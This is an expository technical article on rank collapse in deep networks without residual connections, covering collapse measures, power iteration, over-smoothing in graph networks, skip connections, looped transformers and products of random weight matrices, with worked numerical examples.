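# Rank collapse in deep networks without residual connections

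## What rank collapse is and how it is measured

Rank collapse is the loss, with depth, of nearly all the variety in the data passing through a neural network. The vectors that represent different inputs, or different words of one text, turn towards a common direction, and after enough layers the output hardly depends on the input. Most modern networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer unchanged. Rank collapse is strongest in networks without them, where the only route from input to output runs through every layer. The simplest explanation is power iteration, a numerical method in which repeated multiplication by the same matrix leaves only one direction. Papers differ in what they mean by collapse, which objects they study and which measures they use, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same network.

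### Layers, tokens and skip connections

A layer multiplies its input vector (an ordered list of numbers) by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative entries with zero. The output vectors are the layer's activations. The layer's width is the number of entries in each output vector, and the network's depth is the number of layers. Without nonlinearities and biases, the network is a product of matrices, and theorists often study this linear case because they can solve it.

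Before training, the weights are random, usually drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero. Designers choose the scale of that distribution so that activations keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) points out that keeping the size steady does not stop the activations for different inputs from converging in direction. Many theorems on rank collapse describe untrained networks.

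Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector. These vectors form the rows of the token matrix. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, alternates self-attention layers with feedforward layers. Self-attention mixes tokens by taking weighted averages of their vectors, while feedforward layers process each token separately. The weights form the attention matrix, which has non-negative entries and rows that each sum to one.

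An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The dominant eigenvector is the one whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. The eigenvalue gap is the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest, and it sets the speed of power iteration, with a smaller ratio giving a faster collapse. Every matrix, including a non-square one, also has singular values. A matrix turns a sphere of radius one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. If one is large and the rest are tiny, the ellipsoid is long and thin. Eigenvalues govern what happens when the same matrix is applied repeatedly, but most measures of collapse use singular values, which describe a single application.

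The Jacobian of a network is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the transposes of these same matrices to carry it back to the early weights. If the Jacobian stretches one direction far more than the others, the error signal that reaches those weights is therefore also squeezed toward a single direction.

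With a skip connection (also called a residual connection), a block computes output = input + branch, where the branch is an attention or feedforward layer. The block's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the branch's Jacobian. All singular values of the identity are equal, so the skip connection by itself loses no direction. How much the whole block loses depends on the size of the branch's Jacobian relative to the identity, which *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) calls the branch-to-skip ratio.

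Networks also contain normalisation steps, which differ in what they rescale. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) introduced RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. This fixes the vector's length without changing its direction. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. The vector (1, 3) becomes about (0.45, 1.34) under RMSNorm and (−1, 1) under LayerNorm. Both methods then multiply the entries by trainable gains, which start at one. Batch normalisation, as *Layer Normalization* (2016) describes it, takes a single coordinate and normalises its values over many training cases. It is the only one of these methods that makes one input's activations depend on the other inputs. In a transformer block, pre-norm normalises the input of the branch, and post-norm normalises the sum of the branch's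 output and the skip connection.

### What collapses

In fully connected networks, rank collapse is usually measured across a set of different inputs. Daneshmand and colleagues send a batch of examples through a network and collect the activations in a matrix with one column per example. Without normalisation, this matrix approaches rank one as depth grows, so the activations for all the examples approach the same line through the origin.

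In transformers, the matrix whose rank is measured is more often the token matrix of a single text. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) prove in *Attention is not all you need* that self-attention alone drives the rows of this matrix towards being identical. This differs from a collapse across texts, because the tokens within each text can merge into one vector while that vector still differs from text to text.

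Rank can also be measured on the Jacobian. *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) defines the rank of a network as the rank of its Jacobian, and Everett measures the Jacobian separately from the activations. In a linear network the two are closely tied, because the activations are the Jacobian times the inputs. In other networks they can differ. For example, if a layer adds the same very large vector to every input, the outputs all point in nearly the same direction, but the Jacobian is the identity and no information is lost.

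Vectors can become alike in more than one way. They can become identical, with the same direction and length. They can become parallel, so that they lie on one line but may differ in length or point in opposite directions. They can also shrink towards zero, which brings them close together in distance even if their directions stay as varied as before.

Researchers studying graph neural networks have confused shrinking with alignment. These networks give a vector to each node of a graph and repeatedly mix the vectors of neighbours. The usual measure there is the Dirichlet energy, a sum of squared differences between neighbouring nodes' vectors. In *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, Roth and Liebig (2023) ran three common graph networks with random weights on Cora, a standard benchmark graph. The energy fell to zero with depth, but so did the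 overall size of the activations. When they doubled the weights, neither vanished, which showed that the energy had fallen because the activations were shrinking.

The remedy is to divide by the overall size of the vectors before comparing them. *Controllable AI* (2026) does this when it plots the collapse of tokens in a transformer and in a state space model, a competing architecture for sequences. RMSNorm and LayerNorm have a similar effect inside the network, where they turn vectors that point the same way into identical vectors. Parallel vectors in a normalised network therefore differ mainly when they point in opposite directions.

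### Exact rank and its substitutes

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, or equivalently the number of its linearly independent rows. It is nearly useless for measured data. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call it ill-posed because a tiny perturbation can change it, and Feng and colleagues note that even slight Gaussian noise gives almost any matrix full rank. Software therefore counts only the singular values above a threshold. The routine that Daneshmand and colleagues used treats a singular value as zero if it is below 10⁻⁷ times the width times the largest singular value. At their width of 128, a reported rank of one means that every other singular value is below roughly 1/80,000 of the largest. A matrix is effectively rank one well before it reaches that point.

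Continuous measures avoid the threshold. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed one in 2007 for signal processing. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results pₖ add up to one like probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It lies between one and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero constant does not change it.

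Two other measures are computed directly from the vectors. Mean cosine similarity is the average cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors, and it equals one when they all point in the same direction. Token spread is the distance from the token matrix to the nearest matrix with identical rows. Dong and colleagues call this distance the "residual", which is different from a residual connection.

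These numbers can be far apart for the same matrix. For example, three tokens with the vectors (5.774, 0.071, 0.041), (5.774, −0.071, 0.041) and (5.774, 0, −0.082) form a matrix with singular values 10, 0.1 and 0.1. Its exact rank is three, the maximum. For the effective rank, the shares are 10/10.2, 0.1/10.2 and 0.1/10.2, and their entropy is 0.110, which gives an effective rank of exp(0.110) = 1.12. The stable rank is (100 + 0.01 + 0.01)/100 = 1.0002. The table adds the remaining measures and shows the effect of dividing every entry by a thousand or of centring, which means subtracting the average token from each row. Distances and norms in the table are square roots of summed squares.

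| Measure | Original matrix | Divided by 1,000 | Centred over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 1.0002 | 1.0002 | 2 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | −0.5 |
| Token spread | 0.141 | 0.00014 | 0.141 |
| Token spread divided by matrix norm | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1 |

Division by a thousand changes only the raw token spread, which is the trap that Roth and Liebig described. Centring changes nearly everything. What the tokens share is their average, and once it is gone the small differences that remain fill both of the directions still available. Neither column is wrong, but a paper has to state which one it reports. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, centre over tokens and count a network as collapsed when the stable rank falls below 1.5, so by their rule the three tokens above have not collapsed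 at all. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) also centres by default. (LayerNorm does not do this job, since it subtracts the mean of one token's entries and not the mean over tokens.)

Effective rank and stable rank can also disagree badly when the matrix is wide. If one singular value is 10 and a thousand others are 0.1, the stable rank is 1.1, which looks like collapse, but the effective rank is about 720. The stable rank is low because it measures how far one direction dominates. Effective rank also gives weight to the many weak directions, whose singular values here add up to ten times the large one.

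Mean cosine similarity can also miss rank collapse. If half of a large set of vectors point one way along a line and half point the opposite way, the average is close to zero even though the rank is one. Squaring the cosines before averaging, as in one of the loss terms that Hofmann and Mäder tested, removes the problem.

Distance measures are unreliable when there are outliers. Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, drew fifty points in the plane, all but one on a single line. One common distance measure had nearly the same value for this set as for randomly scattered points, and the Dirichlet energy also failed to detect the alignment. Zhang and colleagues recommend continuous ranks for this reason, and because these ranks do not require knowing the dominant direction in advance. The names of these ranks vary between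 papers. Zhang and colleagues use "numerical rank" for the stable rank defined above and "stable rank" for another formula. Ipsen and Saibaba list "effective rank" among the other names for stable rank.

Which theorems apply also depends on whether rank is measured exactly or continuously. The exact rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed that of any factor, and Feng and colleagues use this to show that the rank of a network's Jacobian cannot rise from one layer to the next. Effective rank can rise under multiplication. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1 has effective rank 1.06, but multiplying it by a diagonal matrix with entries 0.1 and 10 gives the identity, which has effective rank 2. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can likewise raise the stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum. A later layer could therefore in principle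 undo a collapse of effective rank, so the steady decline seen in deep networks needs a further explanation, such as power iteration.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that skip connections generically prevent rank collapse because adding a layer's output to its input almost always raises the exact rank. But the exact rank can rise while the matrix stays close to rank one, as when its singular values change from (10, 0, 0) to (10, 0.001, 0).

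### Collapse caused by the training objective

"Representation collapse" is a broader term than "rank collapse". Cirrincione uses a close variant of it for four different failures of transformers, including one in which attention concentrates on too few tokens. Its other main use is in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from data without labels, for instance by giving similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. A network can meet that objective perfectly by giving every picture the same vector. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, the vectors vary in only a few directions; *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023) describes it as dimensions losing their meaning during training. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) tracks such a collapse with effective rank and mean cosine similarity, which are also used to measure collapse caused by depth. A bad objective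 can cause collapse even in a shallow network, and does so as training proceeds, whereas collapse caused by depth is already present with random weights, before training. A low effective rank in a trained network could have either cause, and measuring the same architecture before training and at several depths helps to tell which.

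## One matrix applied at every layer: power iteration and graph networks

Rank collapse is easiest to follow in a network where every layer multiplies its input by the same square matrix A, with no biases, nonlinear functions or skip connections. Such a network turns an input x into Ax after one layer, A²x after two and Aᴸx after L. This is power iteration, and it brings nearly all inputs onto the same line.

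### Why repeated multiplication aligns inputs

Suppose A has n independent eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ, numbered so that their eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ decrease in absolute value. Any input is then a weighted sum of the eigenvectors:

x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

Each layer multiplies each term by its own eigenvalue. After L layers the result is

Aᴸx = λ₁ᴸ (c₁v₁ + c₂(λ₂/λ₁)ᴸv₂ + … + cₙ(λₙ/λ₁)ᴸvₙ)

The number in front of the bracket changes the vector's length and perhaps its sign, but not the line it lies on. Inside the bracket, the v₁ term stays the same and the others shrink. The v₂ term shrinks most slowly, by a factor of |λ₂/λ₁| (the eigenvalue gap) per layer.

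For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalue 3 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. One layer turns them into (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. Two layers give (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a cosine of 0.976, and three give (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a cosine of 0.997. The two outputs become nearly parallel because the part they share triples at each layer while their difference stays at (1, −1).

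At this ratio of 1/3, five layers cut the size of the v₂ term relative to the v₁ term to below 1% of its original value. The same reduction takes 44 layers at a ratio of 0.9 and 459 at a ratio of 0.99. After 100 layers at a ratio of 0.99, 37% of the v₂ term's original relative size remains, so a theorem about the limit of infinite depth may not describe a network of practical depth well.

Rescaling the vectors does not prevent the collapse. Multiplying a vector by a number s before or after a layer gives the same result, because A(sx) = s(Ax). All the rescaling factors can therefore move to the front of the formula and combine into a single number. With RMSNorm after every layer, the outputs (14, 13) and (13, 14) become about (1.04, 0.96) and (0.96, 1.04), and their cosine is still 0.997. Normalisation removes the growth or decay of the activations, so someone who monitors only their size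 can miss the collapse.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix C, and its learned gains multiply it by a diagonal matrix G. If the gains are the same at every layer, the network iterates GCA instead of A, and the outputs align with the dominant eigenvector of GCA. In the example, C removes the component along (1, 1). With all gains equal to 1, one layer maps (1, 0) to (1, −1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 1), so the two outputs point in opposite directions along the same line. The argument does not extend to biases, which add a vector that does not scale with the input, or to batch normalisation, where the rescaling depends on the other inputs.

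### When inputs do not align

The derivation requires one eigenvalue to be larger than all the others in absolute value. If two tie for largest, the components along both their eigenvectors remain, so different inputs can still produce outputs that point in different directions within the plane spanned by those eigenvectors. If the tied eigenvalues have opposite signs, such as 3 and −3, the output also alternates between two directions from layer to layer.

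A real matrix can have complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs of equal absolute value. If such a pair has the largest absolute value, the outputs settle into a plane and keep rotating within it. The 2×2 matrix for a 90-degree rotation has eigenvalues i and −i, and every real matrix close enough to it also has a complex pair. Roth's (2024) claim in *Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing* that almost every matrix has a single largest eigenvalue is therefore too strong for real matrices.

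Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations and reflections, preserve all lengths and angles, so two inputs are as far apart after a thousand layers as they were at the start.

A defective matrix has too few eigenvectors to express every input as a combination of them. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has only one eigenvector, (1, 0), up to scaling. After L layers, it turns (0, 1) into (L, 1). The second entry shrinks relative to the first as 1/L, so it takes 100 layers to fall to 1%. Inputs still align with (1, 0), but far more slowly than under exponential decay.

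Some inputs have no component along the dominant eigenvector. In the first example, (1, −1) stays (1, −1) at every layer. On a computer, however, rounding errors usually add a small dominant component to such inputs, which then grows. If the error is one part in ten million and the ratio is 1/3, this component becomes larger than the rest of the vector after 15 layers.

### Adding the identity

With a skip connection, each layer computes x + Ax, which multiplies x by I + A, where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors stay the same and each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 + λ. In the example, the eigenvalues 3 and 1 become 4 and 2. The ratio of the smaller to the larger rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the inputs still align, but more slowly.

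Dividing the branch by the network's total depth L limits the alignment. Each layer then computes x + Ax/L, and the ratio over the whole network is ((1 + 1/L)/(1 + 3/L))ᴸ. As L grows, this ratio falls towards e⁻² (about 0.135) but never reaches it, so the cosine between the two outputs stays below 0.964 at any depth.

| Layers | Cosine, no skip connection | Cosine, skip connection | Cosine, skip connection and branch divided by depth |
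|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.882 | 0.771 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.839 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.961 |

The skip connection also makes the size of the weights matter, because the rate of collapse then depends on how large the branch is relative to the skip. Multiplying A by a constant leaves the ratio of its eigenvalues unchanged, but adding the skip turns eigenvalues of 0.03 and 0.01 into 1.03 and 1.01. Cutting the v₂ term to 1% then takes 235 layers instead of 5.

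When the matrix has negative eigenvalues, a skip connection can speed up the collapse instead of slowing it. If the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5, adding the identity turns them into 2 and 0.5, and the ratio of the smaller magnitude to the larger falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The skip connection can also change which direction survives. With eigenvalues −1 and 0.5, the −1 direction dominates without a skip connection. Adding the identity gives 0 and 1.5, so the first layer removes the −1 direction and leaves only the other.

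### Over-smoothing in graph networks

Many graph networks apply the same averaging matrix at every layer, although few networks do this with a weight matrix. Graph networks store the nodes' vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and each layer replaces X with σ(AXW), where A averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours, W transforms the features and σ is the nonlinear function. W usually differs from layer to layer. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design, A depends only on the graph, so it is the same at every layer.

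In a graph of three nodes in a row, where each node averages its value with those of its neighbours, the averaging matrix has eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/6. If the nodes start with the values 1, 0 and 0, and the weight matrix is the identity, one layer gives 0.5, 0.333 and 0. After five layers the values are 0.301, 0.286 and 0.270, all approaching 2/7. Researchers call this over-smoothing. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats it as the same effect as the rank collapse of tokens under self-attention, where the averaging weights change with the input.

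A GCN scales its averages slightly differently. The dominant eigenvector of its matrix has the entry √(d + 1) for a node with d neighbours, so in the three-node example the values approach the proportions √2 : √3 : √2. The nodes' values can still differ, but the differences depend only on how many neighbours each node has, not on its original data.

Roth shows that this is power iteration in the strict sense when W is also the same at every layer and the network is linear. Stacking the columns of X into one long vector, written vec(X), turns the layer into a single matrix multiplication:

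vec(AXW) = (Wᵀ ⊗ A) vec(X)

The Kronecker product Wᵀ ⊗ A is the matrix made by replacing each entry w of Wᵀ with the block wA. For three nodes with two features each, it is a 6 × 6 matrix. Its eigenvalues are the products of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of W, and its eigenvectors are the Kronecker products of the corresponding eigenvectors. The dominant eigenvector is therefore u ⊗ v₁, where u and v₁ are the dominant eigenvectors of Wᵀ and A. Unstacking it gives the rank-one matrix v₁uᵀ. Each column of X approaches a multiple of v₁, and each node's vector approaches a multiple of u.

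Only A must have an eigenvalue gap. If W has tied or complex largest eigenvalues, u may depend on the input or keep rotating, but X still approaches rank one. Roth therefore defines rank collapse as convergence to rank-one matrices after dividing X by its overall size. Over-smoothing is the special case in which the remaining node pattern is constant or proportional to the square root of the degree.

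If A itself has several eigenvalues tied for largest, more than one pattern survives. This happens in a graph with separate pieces, because each piece has its own dominant eigenvector. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) shows that X then collapses to a low rank that can exceed one. The features may not become strongly correlated, so a measure based on correlation could miss the collapse.

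### Do the weights matter?

The best-known early theorem on over-smoothing did not rule out that the weights could prevent it. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (Oono and Suzuki, 2019) measures the distance from X to the set of fully smoothed matrices. For a connected graph, these are the matrices whose columns are all multiples of v₁. The paper proves that one GCN layer multiplies this distance by at most sλ, where s is the largest singular value of W and λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value.

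The proof treats the three parts of a layer separately. Averaging multiplies the distance by at most λ, the weights multiply it by at most s, and ReLU cannot increase it because v₁ has no negative entries. If sλ is below one, the distance falls exponentially, and two nodes in the same connected piece with the same number of neighbours become indistinguishable. If s is below one, all the activations also shrink to zero.

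The graph determines how restrictive the condition is. Oono and Suzuki applied the theorem to random graphs, in which each pair of nodes has an edge with the same probability. In large, dense graphs of this kind, averaging mixes the nodes quickly and λ is small, so even fairly large weights satisfy the condition.

When sλ exceeds one, the theorem gives no guarantee, and several later papers concluded that large weights could push the nodes apart. However, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* that the measured distance also decayed in experiments where the bound grew, and that the theory did not explain why.

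Roth and Liebig removed the condition by comparing the smoothed and unsmoothed parts of X. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and W triples every vector. Differences between nodes then grow by a factor of 1.5 per layer, but the smoothed part grows by a factor of 3, so the differences halve relative to it at each layer. In general, W acts the same way on each eigenvector's share of X, so its effect cancels and the comparison depends only on the eigenvalues of A.

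Collapse could fail for a particular input if the product of the weight matrices almost cancelled its smoothed part while leaving the rest. Roth and Liebig show that the probability of such weights falls exponentially with depth, so their result is probabilistic. It also assumes a linear network.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*, calculated the exact rate of collapse for linear networks with random weights. They measured the sum of the node vectors' squared distances from their mean, divided by the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. For averaging matrices whose rows sum to one, the square root of this ratio eventually shrinks by a factor of |λ₂| per layer, whatever distribution the weights come from, apart from degenerate cases. In the three-node example, the square root halves at every layer. None of these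 results covers ReLU networks with large weights, because Oono and Suzuki include ReLU but need small weights, and the theorems that allow any weights leave out ReLU.

### Skip connections in graph networks

With a skip connection, a linear layer computes X + AXW. If A is symmetric, the components of X along its eigenvectors still do not mix. The component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is a row vector, which each layer multiplies by I + λW. Each component therefore grows at its own rate, and the fastest-growing one dominates after many layers. Unlike in the network without a skip connection, the weights help determine which component dominates.

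Chen and colleagues turn this into a formula. In the simplest case, where W is the same at every layer, the rate of over-smoothing is the fastest growth among the non-constant patterns divided by the fastest growth overall. They prove that the skip connection slows over-smoothing for several families of weights. In some cases the ratio is one, which rules out exponential over-smoothing. Their theorem for fixed weights assumes a condition on the signs and sizes of the eigenvalues. The skip connection speeds up collapse in the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 and −0.5, which doesn't meet this condition.

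In a graph of three connected nodes, a skip connection can remove over-smoothing completely. If each node averages only the other two and the weights multiply the result by −1, the layer's eigenvalues are −1 for the constant pattern and 0.5, twice, for the differences between nodes. Without a skip connection, the nodes converge to a common value whose sign flips at every layer. With one, each layer subtracts the mean of the three nodes and multiplies the remainder by 1.5, so only the differences remain.

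*Understanding convolution on graphs via energies* (2022) proves a general version of this. If the negative eigenvalues of W are strong enough, a linear GCN with a skip connection converges to the pattern that varies most sharply between neighbours. On most graphs, removing the skip connection makes this outcome impossible. (The exceptions are bipartite graphs, whose nodes fall into two groups with edges only between the groups.)

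But convergence to a sharp pattern is still rank collapse if only that pattern remains. The triangle keeps two patterns because 0.5 occurs twice, whereas a less symmetrical graph would usually keep one. A skip connection can therefore prevent over-smoothing without preventing rank collapse, so the theorem of Chen and colleagues is consistent with Roth's experiments. Roth ran 14 graph network designs with random weights and ReLU for 96 layers on a social network of 34 people, using 50 random starts. GCNs collapsed to rank one in every run, with or without a skip connection, as did graph attention networks and a design with negative edge weights meant to prevent over-smoothing.

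Several designs did not collapse. Some used batch normalisation or a similar method, others used gates or more complex nonlinear transformations, and another group added a share of the original input back at each layer. The effect of adding the input back can also be worked out by hand. Dividing the matrix of the first example by six gives a matrix A with eigenvalues 1/2 and 1/6. If each layer computes Ax + x₀, where x₀ is the input, the component along each eigenvector converges to 1/(1 − λ) times its original size, which here is 2 and 1.2 times. The cosine between the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) levels off at 0.47.

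This protection fails if the repeated part grows. With the original eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the (1, 1) component grows roughly as 3ᴸ, so the original input soon becomes negligible. Roth similarly found that GCNII, which re-adds its input, kept its rank with standard weights but collapsed with doubled weights.

Roth and Liebig propose a different remedy, in which each layer adds the results of several averaging matrices with separate weights, A₁XW₁ + A₂XW₂ and so on. This is a sum of Kronecker products, which can amplify different node patterns in different features if the averaging matrices have different dominant eigenvectors. A skip connection fits this form with the identity as one of the matrices, but every vector is an eigenvector of the identity, so it adds no new pattern. This is why the GCN with a skip connection could still collapse. Several attention heads do not help either, because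 all their averaging matrices have the constant pattern as their dominant eigenvector.

### What training changes

Most of these results concern random or arbitrary weights, and training might find the rare weights that avoid collapse. Roth and Liebig tested this by training eight-layer networks on nine standard datasets and measuring how well they fit the data. Networks with two unrestricted averaging matrices fit almost perfectly within 250 training steps. Networks with one matrix, or with two whose rows summed to one, trained more slowly and less stably, and those with two such matrices mostly ended with a higher error. Making the vectors wider did not help on the one dataset where they tried it. Since these networks used ReLU, the results suggest that the limit found in the linear theory also affects nonlinear networks in practice.

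*Backward Oversmoothing* (2025) also reports that plain deep graph networks generally do not learn to counteract over-smoothing, even though better solutions exist. Larger initial weights could help but can make the gradients explode.

Park and colleagues argue instead that the problem researchers have blamed on averaging comes mostly from shrinking activations. They measured 128-layer networks on two datasets, removing one part of the layer at a time. With averaging alone, the usual measures of over-smoothing fell slowly. In an ordinary fully connected network, which has weights and ReLU but no averaging, they fell about as fast as in the full graph network. The activations had shrunk to zero within the first few layers, which Park and colleagues attribute to a standard initialization that makes the weights too small for ReLU.

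This fits Roth and Liebig's warning that shrinking can be mistaken for alignment, but it does not show that averaging is harmless, because power iteration predicts a slow decline under averaging alone when the graph's eigenvalue ratio is close to one.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues gave every node the same starting vector and then trained the networks. The graph attention networks, for which identical vectors are the collapsed state, failed to recover. GCNs still reached at least 91.3% of the accuracy they had with the real features, and from this they concluded that GCNs can escape over-smoothing. However, a GCN collapses to identical vectors only on graphs where every node has the same number of neighbours. On other graphs, the first layer can separate the nodes by their degree, and later layers can build on that. Starting each node of degree d at √(d + 1) times a common vector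 would be a stricter test, because Oono and Suzuki proved that a GCN cannot leave that state.

Their most practical result is that skip connections and batch normalisation together kept accuracy stable in GCNs of up to 1,024 layers. Adding depth still helped little on many datasets, although relatively deep networks gave the best results on three of the eight. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) takes a position between the two views. It treats graph networks as recurrent networks, which reuse their weights, and finds that over-smoothing is directly related to the mechanism that makes gradients vanish.

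### Transformers that reuse one block

Some recent language models apply the same weights repeatedly. *Looped Transformers* (2026) defines a looped transformer as one that gets some or all of its depth by passing its activations through one shared block several times. Under strict sharing, every pass uses the same weights. Under relaxed sharing, each pass also has some parameters of its own. Looping is appealing because the same model can spend more computation on harder problems by making more passes.

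The block contains attention and nonlinear functions, so it is not a single matrix, but power iteration still approximately describes its behavior near a fixed point, a set of activations that the block returns unchanged. Each pass multiplies a small deviation from that point by almost the same matrix, the block's Jacobian at the fixed point. If all its eigenvalues are below one in absolute value, the deviation shrinks and usually lines up with the dominant eigenvector. Power iteration thus describes how the activations approach a fixed point, but not whether different inputs reach the same one.

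In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) studied that question for looped networks that receive their input only at the start. A fixed point must satisfy as many equations as there are activations, so the solutions are normally isolated points. A continuous line of fixed points would require the Jacobian to have an eigenvalue of exactly one. Labovich proves, under a mild assumption, that for almost all parameter values it has no such eigenvalue. The fixed points are therefore countable, and there are finitely many if each pass ends with normalisation. Such a network can only sort its inputs into groups. All the inputs in a group that converges reach the same activations, and the derivative of the output with respect to the input vanishes exponentially with the number of passes.

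Feeding the original input into every pass avoids this limit, because each input then has its own fixed points. Labovich proves that combining this repeated input with normalisation at the end of each pass reliably allows stable fixed points that vary with the input. In tests on chess, sudoku and running sums of bits, small looped transformers without the repeated input always scored far below those with it on harder problems. On the running sums, they were trained on 32 bits and scored 0% on 512 bits in every configuration. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) also describes looped language models as approaching fixed points with depth, and notes that injecting the input makes those points depend on it.

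Repeating the input and adding skip connections do not always prevent collapse. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model of 3.5 billion parameters with two opening layers, a shared block of four layers and two closing layers. With 32 passes through the block, the model has an effective depth of 132 layers. The block has skip connections and receives the embedded input on every pass, but the first large training run still collapsed. The correlation between the vectors of different tokens rose with each pass and quickly reached 1.0, so the model produced the same activations for every token in a text.

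In their second run, Geiping and colleagues switched to pre-norm, scaled the embeddings and had the model learn how to combine the input with the looping activations. The correlation came close to 1.0 at the start but fell after about 150 steps. But the model had learned to ignore the incoming activations, and it predicted text equally well with 1 pass and with 32. The third run restored the original design, which normalises both before each branch and after each sum, and used a tenth of the first run's learning rate. The correlation never came close to 1.0, and the model improved with more passes. Several settings changed between runs, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause. The collapse did not appear in smaller models, where every type of normalisation worked.

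*DeepLoop* (2026) explains why looped models may need weaker branches, though its argument concerns training updates, not the alignment of activations. A shared weight receives a gradient from every pass. If those gradients point in the same direction, their sum grows in proportion to the number of passes, and each pass then uses the enlarged update. *DeepLoop* therefore shrinks the branch relative to the skip connection more than a network with separate layers would need.

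Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026), in *LoopFormer*, looked for signs of collapse across loops by measuring the mean cosine similarity between tokens and the similarity between activations at different passes. In looped models trained to stop after any number of passes, both measures barely changed with further looping, and prediction stagnated. The simplest of these models had a perplexity (lower is better) of 12.61 after two passes, 11.66 after four and 11.60 after eight. Their own model receives the position and size of each step as extra inputs, and its perplexity kept falling over the same passes, from 14.30 to 11.12 and then 10.28. Its tokens became more similar over most of the passes, so a moderate increase in similarity did not stop the model from improving.

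High similarity between passes is weak evidence of rank collapse, because it occurs in any model that has reached a fixed point, even if each input has its own fixed point and the answer is correct. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that measurements taken after a model reaches its fixed point give no information about the computation that led there. It illustrates this with 64 looped transformers that all solved their training tasks perfectly but ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer problems.

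Comparing the outputs for different inputs is more informative. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) did this with a pretrained looped language model. On a test of carrying digits, the model's accuracy was 0.69 at eight passes and zero from 32 passes on, where every input produced the same wrong token. On other tasks, the activations had not reached a fixed point at any of the 2,585 token positions measured, so a model can give the same answer to different inputs while its activations are still changing. Adding a small set of weights, trained to keep the activations at up to 128 passes close to those at eight, made deeper looping safe but did not make the extra passes useful.

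## A different random matrix at every layer: fully connected networks

In an ordinary fully connected network, each layer has its own weight matrix. These matrices generally share no eigenvector, so the direction that one layer stretches most has no special role in the next, and the power iteration argument doesn't apply directly. Inputs still align, because after many layers the product of the matrices stretches one direction far more than any other.

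### Alignment without a fixed direction

A small example alternates between two matrices. A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and B has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Applying only A repeatedly would pull inputs towards the line at 45 degrees, and applying only B would pull them towards the line at 0 degrees. The table shows how the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) change through six layers.

| Layer | Matrix | Direction of first output | Direction of second output | Angle between them |
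|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0° | 90° | 90° |
| 1 | A | 26.6° | 63.4° | 36.9° |
| 2 | B | 9.5° | 33.7° | 24.2° |
| 3 | A | 31.6° | 41.2° | 9.6° |
| 4 | B | 11.6° | 16.3° | 4.7° |
| 5 | A | 32.6° | 34.6° | 2.0° |
| 6 | B | 12.0° | 13.0° | 0.9° |

The outputs converge toward each other while their common direction alternates between about 33 and 12 degrees. Neither angle is the direction of an eigenvector of A or B. With a new random matrix at every layer, the common direction follows no pattern.

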